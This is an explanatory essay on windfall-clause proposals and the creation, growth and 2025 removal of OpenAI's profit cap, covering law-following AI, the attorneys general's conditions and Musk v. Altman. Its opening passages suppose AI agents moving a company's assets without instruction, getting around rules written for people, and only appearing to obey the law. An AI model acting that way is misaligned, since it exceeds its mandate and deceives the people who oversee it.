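Leike's critique partly inspired O'Keefe's work on AI systems designed to obey the law. In *Law-Following AI 3*, O'Keefe argues that AI that would break the law makes promises about what happens after advanced AI arrives less credible. Suppose two companies agree to share their profits, and one has an AI agent that aims to maximize its share value. The agent could move that company's assets to where the other couldn't claim them, even if no manager had told it to.

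The later version of the proposal, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, and should refuse illegal orders as a conscientious employee would. It emphasizes core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An agent that followed those rules would refuse to bribe a judge or forge accounts, but it might still help its company break a contract, which is usually not a crime.

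A company's AI agents might also be very good at finding legal ways to avoid paying. Every method described above, from splitting the company to selling early, could be legal under a badly written clause. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the related problem that large numbers of AI agents could learn to get around rules written for people, such as those against manipulating financial markets. To protect a windfall clause, the agents would have to respect its purpose as well as its wording, but the company would have a strong incentive to prefer agents that did not.

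Outsiders would also need a way to check that the agents obeyed the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) argues that a legal duty without verification could reward AI that only appears to follow the law. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal and its open questions at an August 2025 workshop, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

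### What if the company is stronger than the courts?

A company that owed a windfall payment would be one of the most powerful organizations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it might bribe, threaten or manipulate judges, witnesses, lawmakers or the police. They note that the clause would reduce this danger slightly by taking some of the company's money. In their 2060 example, though, the company would still keep more than $4.5 trillion of that year's pre-tax profits.

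A company might be able to avoid paying legally, by persuading the distributor to accept new terms or lobbying for a law that cancelled such pledges. It could also use a suggestion by O'Keefe and colleagues that an appropriate tax should replace the clause so that signatories do not pay twice. The company could offer to support a modest tax in its home country, then claim that it no longer owed anything to the rest of the world. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an independent global body should decide whether a tax is good enough to replace the pledge.

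Other proposed protections include choosing stable courts with wide reach, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would give the company an advantage in a lawsuit. The second is a good idea, but the distributor might have to get that AI from the company it was suing. A third party could hold a copy for the distributor, provided the company kept it up to date.

These measures assume that courts still have power over the company. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to expect the legal order to adapt to superintelligence without deliberate work. O'Keefe and colleagues treat the survival of the rule of law as a larger problem that no windfall clause can solve. If a company could ignore a court order, the distributor could not use its contract to collect the money, and even its shares in the company would be worth only what the company chose to pay on them.

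## How did OpenAI's profit cap work?

The nonprofit that would receive OpenAI's profits above the cap also controlled the company, whereas the recipient under a windfall clause is an outsider with only a contract. Each investor agreed to a separate cap in advance. Investors after the first round accepted caps below 100 times their investment, but the terms reportedly let the caps grow by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI removed the caps that same year.

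### Why OpenAI wanted investors

OpenAI's founders and early backers pledged $1 billion in 2015, but OpenAI says it received only about $130 million, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. Its costs were also rising. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, reports that OpenAI paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016. A project to play the video game Dota 2 probably cost millions of dollars in computing. Google and other rivals had their own data centres and did not have to pay market prices for computing.

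A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so OpenAI created a partnership in which investors and employees could own a limited claim on the profits.

### Who controlled the partnership?

In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, while limited partners supply money and usually have little say. OpenAI's nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners.

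Every limited partner signed an agreement that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came before their returns. OpenAI stated this in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. The cap was therefore only a maximum, and investors were not guaranteed anything. For example, OpenAI said it might merge with another developer to avoid a dangerous race, even if that left investors with nothing.

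Only a minority of the nonprofit's board could hold stakes in the partnership. When investors' interests might conflict with the mission, only members without stakes could vote, including on payouts to investors and employees. This stopped board members from voting themselves money, but they could still feel pressure to please investors whose money OpenAI would need again. Board member Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation was among the first investors, and OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether that counted as a stake of his own.

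Microsoft's $1 billion investment in July 2019 reduced the nonprofit's control. The technology news site GeekWire reviewed court filings that include an internal OpenAI memo from that June. The memo shows that "Major Decisions", such as changes to the company's structure and payouts to partners, needed the consent of limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so although the nonprofit ran the company, it could not make these decisions without Microsoft's approval.

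### What the cap meant for one investor

Suppose someone invested $10 million with a cap of 100 times, and the company paid $50 million a year on that stake. The investor would reach the $1 billion cap after 20 years. After that, the $50 million a year would go to the nonprofit, while other investors kept collecting until they reached their own caps.

The Economist reports that OpenAI could reinvest all its profits until it achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people on most intellectual tasks. Investors and the nonprofit might therefore have had to wait decades for a payout.

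The cap also applied only to returns on investment, so an investor could earn more by doing business with OpenAI. Microsoft sold OpenAI cloud computing and had a licence to its technology that did not cover AGI. In 2019 Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told colleagues that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from cloud computing than from its capped return.

### The order of payments

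*The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) gives the most detailed account of who would be paid first, based on documents Kahn saw about Microsoft's new investment of up to $10 billion. OpenAI's first investors would recover their original money. Microsoft would then take 75% of profits until it had recovered its total investment of $13 billion, and 49% after that until it had made a profit of $92 billion. The other investors and OpenAI's employees would also take 49%, until they had earned about $150 billion. When either group reached its limit, its share would pass to the nonprofit.

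The table shows what this would mean in dollars. It starts after the first investors have recovered their money and assumes that the nonprofit gets the remaining 2% when each group is taking 49%.

| Stage | Profits paid out | To Microsoft | To other investors and employees | To the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft recovers its investment | $17.3 billion | $13 billion | Some or all of the remaining $4.3 billion | Any of the $4.3 billion left over |
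| Both groups take 49% | $187.8 billion | $92 billion | $92 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Microsoft has reached its cap | $118.4 billion | Nothing | $58 billion | $60.4 billion |
| Both groups have reached their caps | All later profits | Nothing | Nothing | Everything |

The nonprofit would have received very little until OpenAI had paid out about $205 billion, and everything paid out after the total passed about $323 billion. Both totals were far off in January 2023, when OpenAI expected revenue of $200 million that year and $1 billion the next.

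The 75% figure is uncertain. Fortune (2023) had reported two days earlier, citing a person familiar with the deal, that Microsoft would take nearly half of the returns while it recovered its investment. It is also unclear whether the $92 billion included the original $13 billion. If it did, Microsoft would have needed about $27 billion less in total profits to reach its cap.

OpenAI did not publish the partnership agreement or a list of its investors' caps, and in 2019 it declined to disclose Microsoft's cap. It is also unclear how the caps worked for employees, who received their stakes in return for work and so had no investment to multiply.

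### How the caps changed

The 100-fold cap applied only to the first round, which did not include Microsoft. OpenAI expected later investors to accept lower multiples because they would take less risk. In 2021 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the cap was in "single digits", apparently meaning the cap for new investors. Microsoft's figures from 2023 fit this, since $92 billion is about seven times $13 billion.

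The lower multiples applied to much larger investments. If Microsoft's $1 billion was 85% of the money invested by 2019, the other partners had put in about $176 million. Even with a cap of 100 times their investment, they could have received at most $17.6 billion, less than a fifth of Microsoft's later limit.

The Economist reported in November 2023 that a rule change would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. Evidence for this appeared in May 2026, at the trial of OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. GeekWire reported on a memo that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had sent to the company's board in January 2023. The memo projected a return of $92 billion. According to a footnote, a 20% annual increase from 2025 could roughly double that return within four years. This fits compound growth, which would multiply the cap by 2.07 in four years, whereas adding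 20% of the original cap each year would multiply it by 1.8.

If OpenAI had kept the caps and this rise had applied to all of them, they would have grown as follows:

| Year | First-round cap | Most that $10 million could receive | Microsoft's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 times | $1 billion | $92 billion |
| 2025 | 120 times | $1.2 billion | $110 billion |
| 2028 | 207 times | $2.1 billion | $191 billion |
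| 2032 | 430 times | $4.3 billion | $396 billion |
| 2036 | 892 times | $8.9 billion | $820 billion |
| 2040 | 1,849 times | $18.5 billion | $1.7 trillion |

A cap that doubles every four years or so affects only investors whose payouts outrun it. Take the $10 million investor again, with payouts starting in 2025. After *t* annual rises, the limit is $1 billion × 1.2ᵗ, while an investor who receives the same amount every year has collected *t* times that amount. To have reached the limit by then, the investor must have received at least this much a year:

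$1 billion × 1.2ᵗ ÷ *t*

This amount is lowest in the fifth and sixth years, at about $498 million, almost 50 times the original investment. An investor who received less than that every year would never reach the cap, whereas $50 million a year would reach a fixed cap in 20 years.

If payouts started at $50 million in 2025 and grew by 50% a year, they would reach the cap in 2035, but at 20% annual growth they would never reach it.

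There was a reasonable case for some increase, because OpenAI could postpone payouts indefinitely and a fixed limit would lose value while investors waited. But 20% a year is much more than inflation required, and twice the 10% that O'Keefe and colleagues used as the cost of capital for internet software firms. For investors discounting at 10%, the present value of their maximum payout would have risen by about 9% for every year of delay. The longer OpenAI took to pay out its profits, the more investors could claim before the nonprofit got its share.

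### How the cap differed from a windfall clause

| | OpenAI's profit cap | The 2020 windfall clause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An investor has received the agreed maximum | A firm's annual profits pass 0.1% of gross world product, with much higher rates above 1% |
| What counts towards the limit | All payouts to that investor over the years | One year's pre-tax profits |
| Growth of the limit | Reportedly 20% a year from 2025 | In line with world output, or about 5% a year on IMF projections to 2031 |
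| Who receives the money | OpenAI's own nonprofit | A separate distributor |
| Who can change the terms | The nonprofit's board, with Microsoft's approval for major decisions | The signatory and the distributor, by agreement |

The profit cap could redirect far more of a very large fortune than the windfall clause. Suppose a company with the 2023 order of payments paid out $1 trillion in profits in 2026, and its caps had not risen. The nonprofit would receive about $740 billion that year and all profits paid out in later years. Under the windfall clause, a company with the same profits would owe about $8.7 billion a year.

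Under the cap, a company could also have to share profits that a windfall clause would not cover. A company that earned $50 billion a year would never owe anything under the windfall clause. If it paid out all its profits, its investors would reach the 2023 caps in about six and a half years. But if it kept raising money from new investors, their claims would delay the sharing.

The nonprofit had the right to the residual and also ran the company. It could see the accounts and refuse a deal designed to move profits elsewhere, whereas a distributor might learn of such a deal only afterwards. But this control meant that no independent party had a contractual right to the residual, so if the board and Microsoft agreed to change the terms, the people the money might have helped had no contract to enforce.

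The nonprofit also did not have to divide the money among the world's population. In 2019, TechCrunch described its planned uses for the money as educational programmes and advocacy, which were unlikely to require trillions of dollars. OpenAI called the cap a "first step" towards sharing the value it created, but left open how the nonprofit would spend a very large sum.

### Was the cap too high to matter?

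Many people at first thought the cap was too high to matter. TechCrunch reported concerns that it was a limit in name only, and suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times the investment might have achieved many of the same goals. In July 2019 Hood wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". At the 2026 trial, Musk was asked about his earlier testimony that capped investor profits would not break OpenAI's promise to remain a nonprofit. He replied, "It depends on how high the cap is", and said that with a very high cap, OpenAI was really a for-profit company (Fortune, 2026).

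The best defence of a high cap is that most risky investments fail. If an investor has a 1% chance of receiving 100 times the original sum and otherwise loses everything, the investment only breaks even on average. With a 10-fold cap, it would need a 10% chance of success to break even. If the payout came after 20 years and the investor discounted it at 10% a year, even an investment with a 100-fold cap would need a chance of about 6.7%. OpenAI also expected AGI to be worth orders of magnitude more than it owed its investors and employees, in which case the nonprofit would still get most of the money.

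That makes a cap of 100 times defensible for the earliest investors, though we can't tell whether they would have accepted a cap of 20 times. The 20% annual rise in the cap is harder to defend because it applied to investments that people had already made. It reduced what the nonprofit could expect to receive without changing the risks those investors had accepted.

OpenAI's growth later made the caps look much less generous. A sale of existing shares in 2021 valued the company at about $14 billion, and the October 2025 restructuring valued it at $500 billion, about 36 times as much. Even if new shares had halved a 2021 investor's percentage of the company, an uncapped stake would have grown about 18-fold in value. A single-digit cap would have ruled out that gain, because nobody would pay more for a capped stake than its maximum payout.

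It is less clear whether the first investors' gains reached the 100-fold cap. If investors had valued OpenAI at $3 billion in 2019, for example, its value would have risen 167-fold by October 2025. The first investors' gain would have been only 100-fold if new shares had reduced their stake by 40%.

Microsoft's stake is stronger evidence that the caps had become a real limit. Microsoft received 27% of the restructured company, worth about $135 billion at the $500 billion valuation. The cap would have limited its profit to $92 billion, or about $110 billion after the first annual rise, and Microsoft might have waited years to collect that much. SoftBank and other investors also made a large investment conditional on OpenAI completing the restructuring, although they may have objected to the nonprofit's control as well as the caps.

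## How was OpenAI's profit cap removed, and who could have stopped it?

OpenAI ended its profit cap on 28 October 2025 by exchanging its investors' capped claims for ordinary shares. Its nonprofit's board, Microsoft and the attorneys general of Delaware and California could each have blocked or delayed the change, but all let it go ahead. The attorneys general got OpenAI to abandon a related plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company, but the terms they published do not mention the cap. The people who stood to gain from the cap could not defend it in court.

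### From the first plan to the final deal

OpenAI (2024) published the first detailed plan on 27 December 2024, proposing to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The corporation would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would receive shares in exchange for its old claims, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care and education. OpenAI did not explicitly say it would remove the profit caps, but ordinary shares have no cap on returns.

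OpenAI removed the cap mainly because it needed to raise more money. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By the end of 2024 its largest competitors were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and OpenAI wrote that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also objected that the old structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of its investors. That restriction was deliberate, since in 2019 OpenAI had made every investor agree that the mission came before their returns.

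Meta, a competitor of OpenAI, urged California's attorney general to block the plan, according to The News International. Elon Musk, who had helped found the company, was already suing it.

On 5 May, OpenAI (2025) reversed half of the plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, said the board decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, attributed the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by her and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

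OpenAI kept the other half of the plan, which was to remove the profit cap. In the same announcement, chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the company would replace its "complex capped-profit structure" with "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". He wrote that the cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

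This is a weak argument for removing the cap. If competition kept OpenAI's profits modest, few investors would reach their limits and the cap would do them little harm. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became extremely profitable despite its competitors, which is the case it was meant for. Competition does give OpenAI a better argument, that investors will prefer companies that offer uncapped shares.

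That October, OpenAI completed the recapitalization, which exchanged the old ownership claims for new ones. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced it as a simplification that left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control. The table compares the old structure with the first plan and the outcome.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
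|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit runs it | The nonprofit has no special control | The nonprofit appoints the company's directors |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| The nonprofit's financial claim | A small stake and the residual | Ordinary shares | Ordinary shares and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold |
| When the mission comes before profit | Always | No guarantee | In decisions about safety and security |

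### How much pressure came from investors?

Ten days after the reversal, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta in a letter, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), that many potential investors had declined to invest because OpenAI did not offer conventional shares. Those who did invest had made their money conditional on "near-term structure changes". Meanwhile, Google was planning to spend $75 billion on AI that year, and Meta up to $65 billion.

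The lawyers were trying to persuade a regulator, so they had reason to stress the danger of refusing. But SoftBank and others had indeed made a large investment conditional on the restructuring. By accepting money on those terms, OpenAI set itself a deadline. Its board, and to some extent the attorneys general, then had to consider what would happen to the company without the money.

The outcome also suggests that investors cared more about removing the cap than about ending nonprofit control. They accepted a deal that kept a form of nonprofit control, but there is no sign that they would have accepted a cap. The comparison is imperfect, because the new form of control was weaker than the old one.

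The need for new money does not fully explain why OpenAI removed the caps on its existing investors' returns. It could have tried to sell uncapped shares to new investors while keeping the old caps. That would have been complicated, and the new shares would still have reduced the nonprofit's residual, but returns on money already invested would have stayed limited. One likely obstacle was Microsoft, which had the largest capped claim and whose agreement OpenAI needed.

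### Who could have said no?

| Party | Source of its power | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's board | It controlled the company, and the nonprofit owned the residual | Approved the deal unanimously |
| Microsoft | A new structure needed its consent | Agreed, and received uncapped shares and new commercial terms |
| Delaware's attorney general | She represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits | Issued a statement of no objection, with conditions |
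| California's attorney general | He supervises charitable assets in California | Agreed not to object, with conditions |
| A federal court | Musk asked it to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure | Dismissed his claims as too late, almost seven months after the deal closed |

The board had the clearest veto. California's promise not to object depended on the board's approval, so a refusal would have stopped the cap's removal. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the directors took advice from independent financial advisers before voting.

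But the directors were poorly placed to bargain with the company for the nonprofit. Seven of the eight also took seats on the board of the new public benefit corporation. Fast Company (2025) noted that the board that had briefly dismissed Altman in 2023 now consisted largely of people more aligned with his goals. The directors may have sincerely believed that OpenAI would fall behind without the deal, and that a nonprofit with a share of a thriving company would do more good than one with the residual of a failing company. Even so, nobody representing the nonprofit had the sole job of getting the best price for the residual.

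Microsoft's veto gave the public no protection, because Microsoft gained from the end of its own cap. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* lists other benefits to Microsoft. It now has access to OpenAI's models, including any AGI, until 2032, whereas under the old deal a declaration of AGI would have ended that access. OpenAI also promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing and any claim to OpenAI's hardware products.

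That left the attorneys general as the only parties with both the power to stop the deal and a duty to the public.

### What did the attorneys general require?

An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer. In Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, the attorney general also represents the people a nonprofit exists to help. For OpenAI, Jennings's office took those people to be "all of humanity". Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news reports about the planned conversion, and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company.

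Her conditions mostly concern control and safety. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security matters, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit's board can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and a second nonprofit director had to leave the company's board within a year.

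The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on 27 October, sets similar conditions. It adds that the company must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

Nothing in either list limits what an investor can earn. California comes closest, with a statement that the deal is "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, which Bonta accepted relying on information from OpenAI. Jennings also said she had worked to ensure the nonprofit was treated fairly in financial terms. Both officials therefore seem to have regarded the residual as property the nonprofit could exchange at a fair price. Neither document takes the alternative view that the residual was a promise to the public, which the nonprofit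 had no right to sell.

There are good reasons for their approach. Charities often need to sell assets, and a rule against it could leave a nonprofit holding a claim that never pays. But the approach depends entirely on the valuation, which the public could not check in this case because OpenAI had not published its investors' caps or the full terms of the nonprofit's right to more shares.

### What can the attorneys general still enforce?

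California's agreement is a contract, and both sides accept that the San Francisco Superior Court will settle disputes about it. The agreement has no end date, and OpenAI cannot leave it without the attorney general's written consent. If OpenAI moved the safety committee to the company's board, for example, Bonta or his successor could sue.

The nonprofit must also give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the company, a new mission, a material cut in the nonprofit's special voting rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense. The notice period gives the state time to seek a court order, but the agreement does not let the state veto the change.

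The list does not include selling the nonprofit's ordinary shares or changing its right to receive more of them. The attorneys general could still challenge a bad sale under their general powers over charities, but the agreement does not guarantee them advance notice. The nonprofit's control also lasts only while it holds a special class of shares, which its own board can decide to give up.

Neither official formally approved the deal. Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given him all the material facts, and he reserved all his other rights. If OpenAI had hidden something important about the value of the residual, he could probably reopen the matter. Restoring the cap would still be very difficult, because investors have since bought shares on the understanding that their returns are unlimited.

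### What did the deal's critics object to?

Not For Private Gain, a coalition that includes a former OpenAI employee and several advocacy lawyers, wrote to the attorneys general in April and May 2025. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions in the outcome and calls the result a substantial improvement on the December plan, but "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission.

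The coalition's legal argument starts from the duties of the nonprofit's directors, who must serve the mission and the public. OpenAI created its commercial arm in 2019 only to fund that mission. The coalition argues that the restructuring made the commercial goals an end in themselves. The mission now has to come first only in safety and security decisions, so the directors can weigh it against profit in other decisions, such as how to lobby governments.

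The coalition would be satisfied on the cap if the nonprofit's shares, plus its right to receive more shares, were worth as much as its old stake and its claim to all profits above the caps. It wants both sides valued using the profit forecasts that OpenAI gave investors. The coalition thinks the deal is unlikely to pass this test, and would consider failure a loss for the public. The test is the right one, but probably only OpenAI and the officials who reviewed the deal have the figures needed to apply it.

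The coalition also doubts that the nonprofit really controls the company. If directors who sit on both boards are mainly loyal to the company, their power to appoint the company's directors is "effectively meaningless". Other shareholders can also dismiss up to a third of the board in any year by a two-thirds vote, so they could remove directors who put the mission first.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business. But the nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, after nearly all of OpenAI's employees supported him, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The episode supports a narrower conclusion, that a legal power to dismiss managers is worth little if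 staff and investors will not accept its use.

### How did OpenAI answer?

In its letter of 15 May 2025, OpenAI answered a petition from a different group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations with some similar objections. The petitioners argued that OpenAI held its assets in charitable trust, so it had to use them for its charitable purpose, and that it had failed to protect those assets. They asked Bonta to stop the restructuring, value the assets properly and give them to charities independent of OpenAI.

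The lawyers replied that the petition attacked a plan OpenAI had dropped. They argued that since the nonprofit would keep control, there was no conversion to stop and no reason to value the nonprofit as if somebody were buying control of it. They also rejected a comparison with nonprofit health providers that became businesses in the 1990s, because special California statutes had governed those cases.

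In their answer on charitable trust, they wrote that the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its "capped and residual equity stakes" in the company. They argued that OpenAI had broken no trust because it had not diverted those stakes to anyone's private benefit.

That was a fair answer in May 2025, when the nonprofit still had both stakes. But it also means that, on OpenAI's own account, the right to profits above the cap was a charitable asset. Five months later the nonprofit gave up that asset in exchange for shares. The letter answers the objections about control well but says very little about the cap. It calls this an exchange for a "substantial equity stake" without explaining how anyone would work out whether the stake was large enough.

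Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* questioned the price, asking the two attorneys general to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. The final stake was worth about $130 billion.

### What did Musk v. Altman decide?

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in a federal court in California. His main claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He said the defendants had broken a duty, which came with his donations, to keep OpenAI a charity, and had made themselves rich at the charity's expense. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

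Musk asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and to award up to $150 billion, which would go to charity. He also wanted Altman off the board, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Altman and OpenAI replied that they had never promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was suing because he had failed to get control of the company. Musk also had a commercial interest, since he had founded a competitor, xAI.

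The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 18 May a jury of nine took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that timeliness was the first question on the verdict form, so the jurors never considered whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

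So no court has ruled on whether OpenAI's assets were in a charitable trust or whether anyone breached it. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the finding "substantive," saying it meant Musk had held his claims back to use against a competitor, but that concerns Musk's conduct rather than whether OpenAI kept its promises.

The profit cap was central to the dispute over whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue, so he needed a breach that happened, or that he discovered, after August 2021. He argued that the breach was not complete until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps. OpenAI answered that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. Before the trial, the judge twice refused to dismiss the case over timing, because the two sides disputed the facts.

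Musk's account of 2023 does not fit the other evidence well. Documents from that year still limited Microsoft's profit to $92 billion, and OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta in May 2025 that the capped-profit company "remains in place today". The 2023 terms weakened the cap by letting it grow 20% a year, but OpenAI did not abolish it until October 2025.

Musk filed his case more than a year before the recapitalization, and the verdict was about earlier events. It does not settle whether OpenAI could lawfully remove the cap, or whether a new challenge to the recapitalization would be too late.

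The case shows how gradual changes can undo a long-term promise. OpenAI went from a nonprofit to a company with capped profits, then let the caps grow, then removed them. Someone who accepts the first step may run out of time to object before the last one. The time limits that protect a windfall clause from late shareholder lawsuits could also block late lawsuits by the distributor. To prevent this, the contract could state that each later change to the promise is a separate breach with its own time limit.

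### Could the result still change?

Musk has said he will appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to The Decoder (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. His chances look poor, because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, quotes the judge as saying "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding. If Musk won, he would probably get another chance to argue his case rather than an order to restore the cap.

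A stock market listing would make the change harder to undo. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed the first papers for a listing but had not decided on the timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing the work that safety and alignment would require (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). The listing is now expected in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

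OpenAI is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, two and a half times its value when the cap ended. It had hoped for more in September, but investors were less interested than it expected. Each new investor will have paid for uncapped shares in good faith, and a court would have to consider the harm to them before undoing the deal that removed the cap. After a stock market listing, investors could include millions of people with pensions or index funds.

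### Who can sue on behalf of humanity?

OpenAI's profit cap was meant to benefit all humanity, but members of the public normally cannot sue a charity for neglecting its purpose. If they could, charities would face many lawsuits from people who disagreed with their spending. The law leaves enforcement to attorneys general, so outsiders like Public Citizen and Not For Private Gain could only write letters.

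The other legal routes were of little use here. A donor can argue that a gift came with conditions, as Musk did, but most people have given OpenAI nothing. California's attorney general can let a private person sue in the state's name, as a "relator", but refused Musk's request to do so. Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can sue if its directors ignore its public purpose, but OpenAI's shareholders were the people who gained when the cap ended.

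The promise therefore depended on the nonprofit's board and two state attorneys general. Both attorneys general are elected by voters in their own states, which probably affects their priorities. The first commitment in California's agreement is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters there, and the introduction mentions jobs and tax revenue. Those are reasonable things for Bonta to want, but people in other countries who might have received money from the residual had no vote in either state and were not represented in the negotiations.

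The attorneys general still achieved more than anyone else. Without going to court, they got one of the world's most valuable companies to give up its plan to end nonprofit control. A private organization would have struggled to do that, and any lawsuit it filed might have ended like Musk's. Public officials can protect a promise like this effectively when they decide it matters, but here they put control and safety ahead of the cap.

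A windfall clause would improve on this by giving a separate distributor a contract it could enforce itself. But the right to enforce a contract would not have been enough to save OpenAI's cap, because the nonprofit that owned the residual agreed to exchange it for something else. A distributor could do the same if the company offered it enough money or appointed friendly people to run it. The contract would have to limit the distributor's freedom to give up its claim, for example by requiring a court to approve any exchange after a public hearing where independent experts explained what the claim was worth.

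## Did OpenAI's nonprofit gain or lose by giving up the cap?

OpenAI's nonprofit probably gave up more than it received, unless the capped company would have struggled to raise money. It exchanged its claim on all profits above the caps for about 26% of the company's shares and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold. The shares are worth more than the old claim if OpenAI is moderately successful, but far less if it becomes as profitable as its founders hoped. Outsiders can only estimate the difference because OpenAI hasn't published the total of the old caps or the size of the warrant.

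### What the nonprofit owns now

When the deal closed in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held a 26% stake in the company worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

The Foundation's percentage has probably fallen since, because OpenAI has sold new shares. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that investors had committed $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, which would give them 14.3% of the company and shrink everyone else's stake by a seventh. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, describes a smaller round in November. After both rounds, the Foundation would own about 22%, worth about $276 billion.

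OpenAI does not appear to have published an updated percentage for the Foundation's stake. The estimate of 22% is too low if investors have not yet paid everything they committed, and too high if OpenAI has also issued shares to employees. Parameter reports 25.8%, from an ownership table that circulated in April, but The VC Corner (2026) notes that a table circulating that week, apparently the same one, was labelled "estimated/reconstructed". The 25.8% figure also seems implausible because selling a seventh of the company should have reduced the Foundation's stake by more than a fifth of a percentage point.

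### How the two claims compare

Let V be the total value that OpenAI's owners have to divide, and C the most that investors and employees could have taken under their caps. The old claim pays V − C, or nothing if V is smaller than C. The new shares pay 0.26V. The two are equal when:

V − C = 0.26V, which means V = C ÷ 0.74

The table uses $370 billion for C, an invented figure chosen because it puts the break-even at $500 billion, OpenAI's valuation when the cap ended. The third column shows the old claim after the caps have grown by the reported 20% a year for ten years, to $2.29 trillion. The last column leaves out the warrant.

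| Value of the company | Old claim, caps of $370 billion | Old claim, after ten annual increases | New 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $30 billion | Nothing | $104 billion |
| $500 billion | $130 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $630 billion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $3.1 trillion | $2.73 trillion | $0.81 trillion | $0.81 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9.63 trillion | $7.71 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

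Once the company's value exceeds the caps, the old claim gains a dollar for every extra dollar of value, while the shares gain 26 cents. But as the caps grow, OpenAI has to be worth more before the old claim is better than the shares. After ten increases, it would have to be worth about $3.1 trillion, or about $1.2 trillion in today's terms at a 10% discount rate.

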